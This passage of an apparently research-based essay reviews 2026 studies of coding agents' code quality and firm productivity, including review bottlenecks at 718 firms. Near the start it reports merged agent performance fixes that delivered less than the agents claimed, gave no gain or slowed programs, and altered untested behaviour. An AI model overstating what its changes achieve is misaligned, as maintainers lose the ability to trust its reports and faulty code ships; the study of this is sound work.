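In real projects, a person's approval often ends the loop, and this too can let faulty code through. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 performance problems that six agents had tried to fix, drawn from 71,677 agent pull requests. They then ran 30 of the fixes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for a successful speed-up, three delivered less than the agent had claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower.

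Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of these changes may be harmless, but a speed-up normally shouldn't change a program's results. With so few reruns, the exact proportions are uncertain. Only 11% of the fixes in the full collection came with a performance test or benchmark, so maintainers often had no measurement to verify the claim.

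Whether agents produce worse code than people depends on the agent and the measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents with similar human ones, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reversed 14.5% of Devin's changes, compared with 11.5% of the human ones, but the rate varied between agents. Overall, the agents' code was less likely than human code to contain certain warning signs of security problems, such as passwords written directly into the program. These agents are more than a year old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current ones rank.

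Large changes seem particularly risky. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) counted quality issues in agents' bug fixes that projects had merged. Cursor's 40 fixes had 331 issues, 233 of them in a single fix. Most of the agents had similar numbers of issues per thousand lines of code. A loop that lets the executor rewrite more than the task requires will therefore tend to add more issues, even if the code is no worse per line.

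Few experiments follow a project through many changes by the same agent. Most benchmarks start every task from code that people have maintained, so a bug from one task can't affect the next. In a real project, unnoticed bugs accumulate. If 2% of merged changes contain an unnoticed bug, the chance of having none is 36% after 50 changes and less than 2% after 200.

Later work can also make such a bug harder to remove. Other code may come to depend on the wrong behaviour, and an agent that writes tests from the existing code may record that behaviour as correct. Agents may also get worse at avoiding new damage over the course of a project, as most of the models in *SWE-CI* did.

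### What happened at 718 firms

The broadest evidence about software teams comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, pull requests and entries in Jira, a task-management program.

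The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton measured how much each firm changed after adopting a tool, then subtracted the change over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted it. This isolates the tool's effect only if all the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. A firm that brought in agents as part of a wider reorganisation could still distort the result.

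After adopting coding agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. They resolved only slightly more Jira issues, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the issues had become bigger.

They attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and led to revisions more often. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, the average review took 49% longer, and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The pull requests didn't become significantly larger, which suggests that the agents' drafts needed more repair.

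Coding agents usually test and revise their work before anyone else sees it. If those inner loops reliably ended in code a team would accept, the share sent back shouldn't have nearly doubled. But about three quarters of pull requests went through without a request for changes, and a request may concern style or design rather than a bug.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, introduced after such code caused outages. AI review tools could explain part of the increase in comments. According to Pipeline Mag, comments per pull request rose 35%, and by March 2026 these tools were writing 23% of all review comments.

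Jellyfish suggested several other explanations when it discussed an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies. Teams may spend more time on requirements, design and deployment than on coding. Engineers may use the hours they save for testing or tidying old code, and cautious firms may give agents mostly low-priority work. It may also be too early to see the benefits. These could each keep the number of finished tasks flat, but they don't explain why reviewers sent more work back.

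Newer data have already changed the results. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November revision covering 655 firms up to August 2026. In the revision, lines of code rose 44% after firms adopted agents, and resolved issues rose 13.7%, a borderline statistically significant result. The August version had ruled out an increase in resolved issues that large. Better agents could be the reason for the change, although the set of firms also changed. Review remained slow, with pull requests taking 56% longer to gain approval.

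The revision found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. Woodruff takes this as a sign that human reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back. That explanation fits the other figures, but bug reports don't include faults that nobody has noticed, and the study has no data on outages. Companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may also be more careful than most.

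Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in different data in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Agents led to far more saved code changes on GitHub, but software releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total usage didn't grow at all. Demirer and colleagues also attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in producing software. The flat usage suggests that demand may be another limit, since people may not want an app even if it works correctly.

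Neither study tests a fully automated loop, because people still did most of the reviewing. About 79% of the firms in the November revision had adopted AI review tools, but human reviewers wrote most of the comments. These reviewers usually knew the code already, and may have known things about the project that nobody had written down. An agent reviewer would need another way to get that information.

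Firms have a strong reason to hand over more of this work. Chen and Stratton's revised model predicts that software output will rise 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current speed, and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 45% of respondents named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by humans.

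Woodruff worries that firms will make review look faster by approving changes more easily, and some targets could encourage this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A team can reach such a goal by writing more good code, but also by splitting its work into smaller requests or letting more faulty code through.
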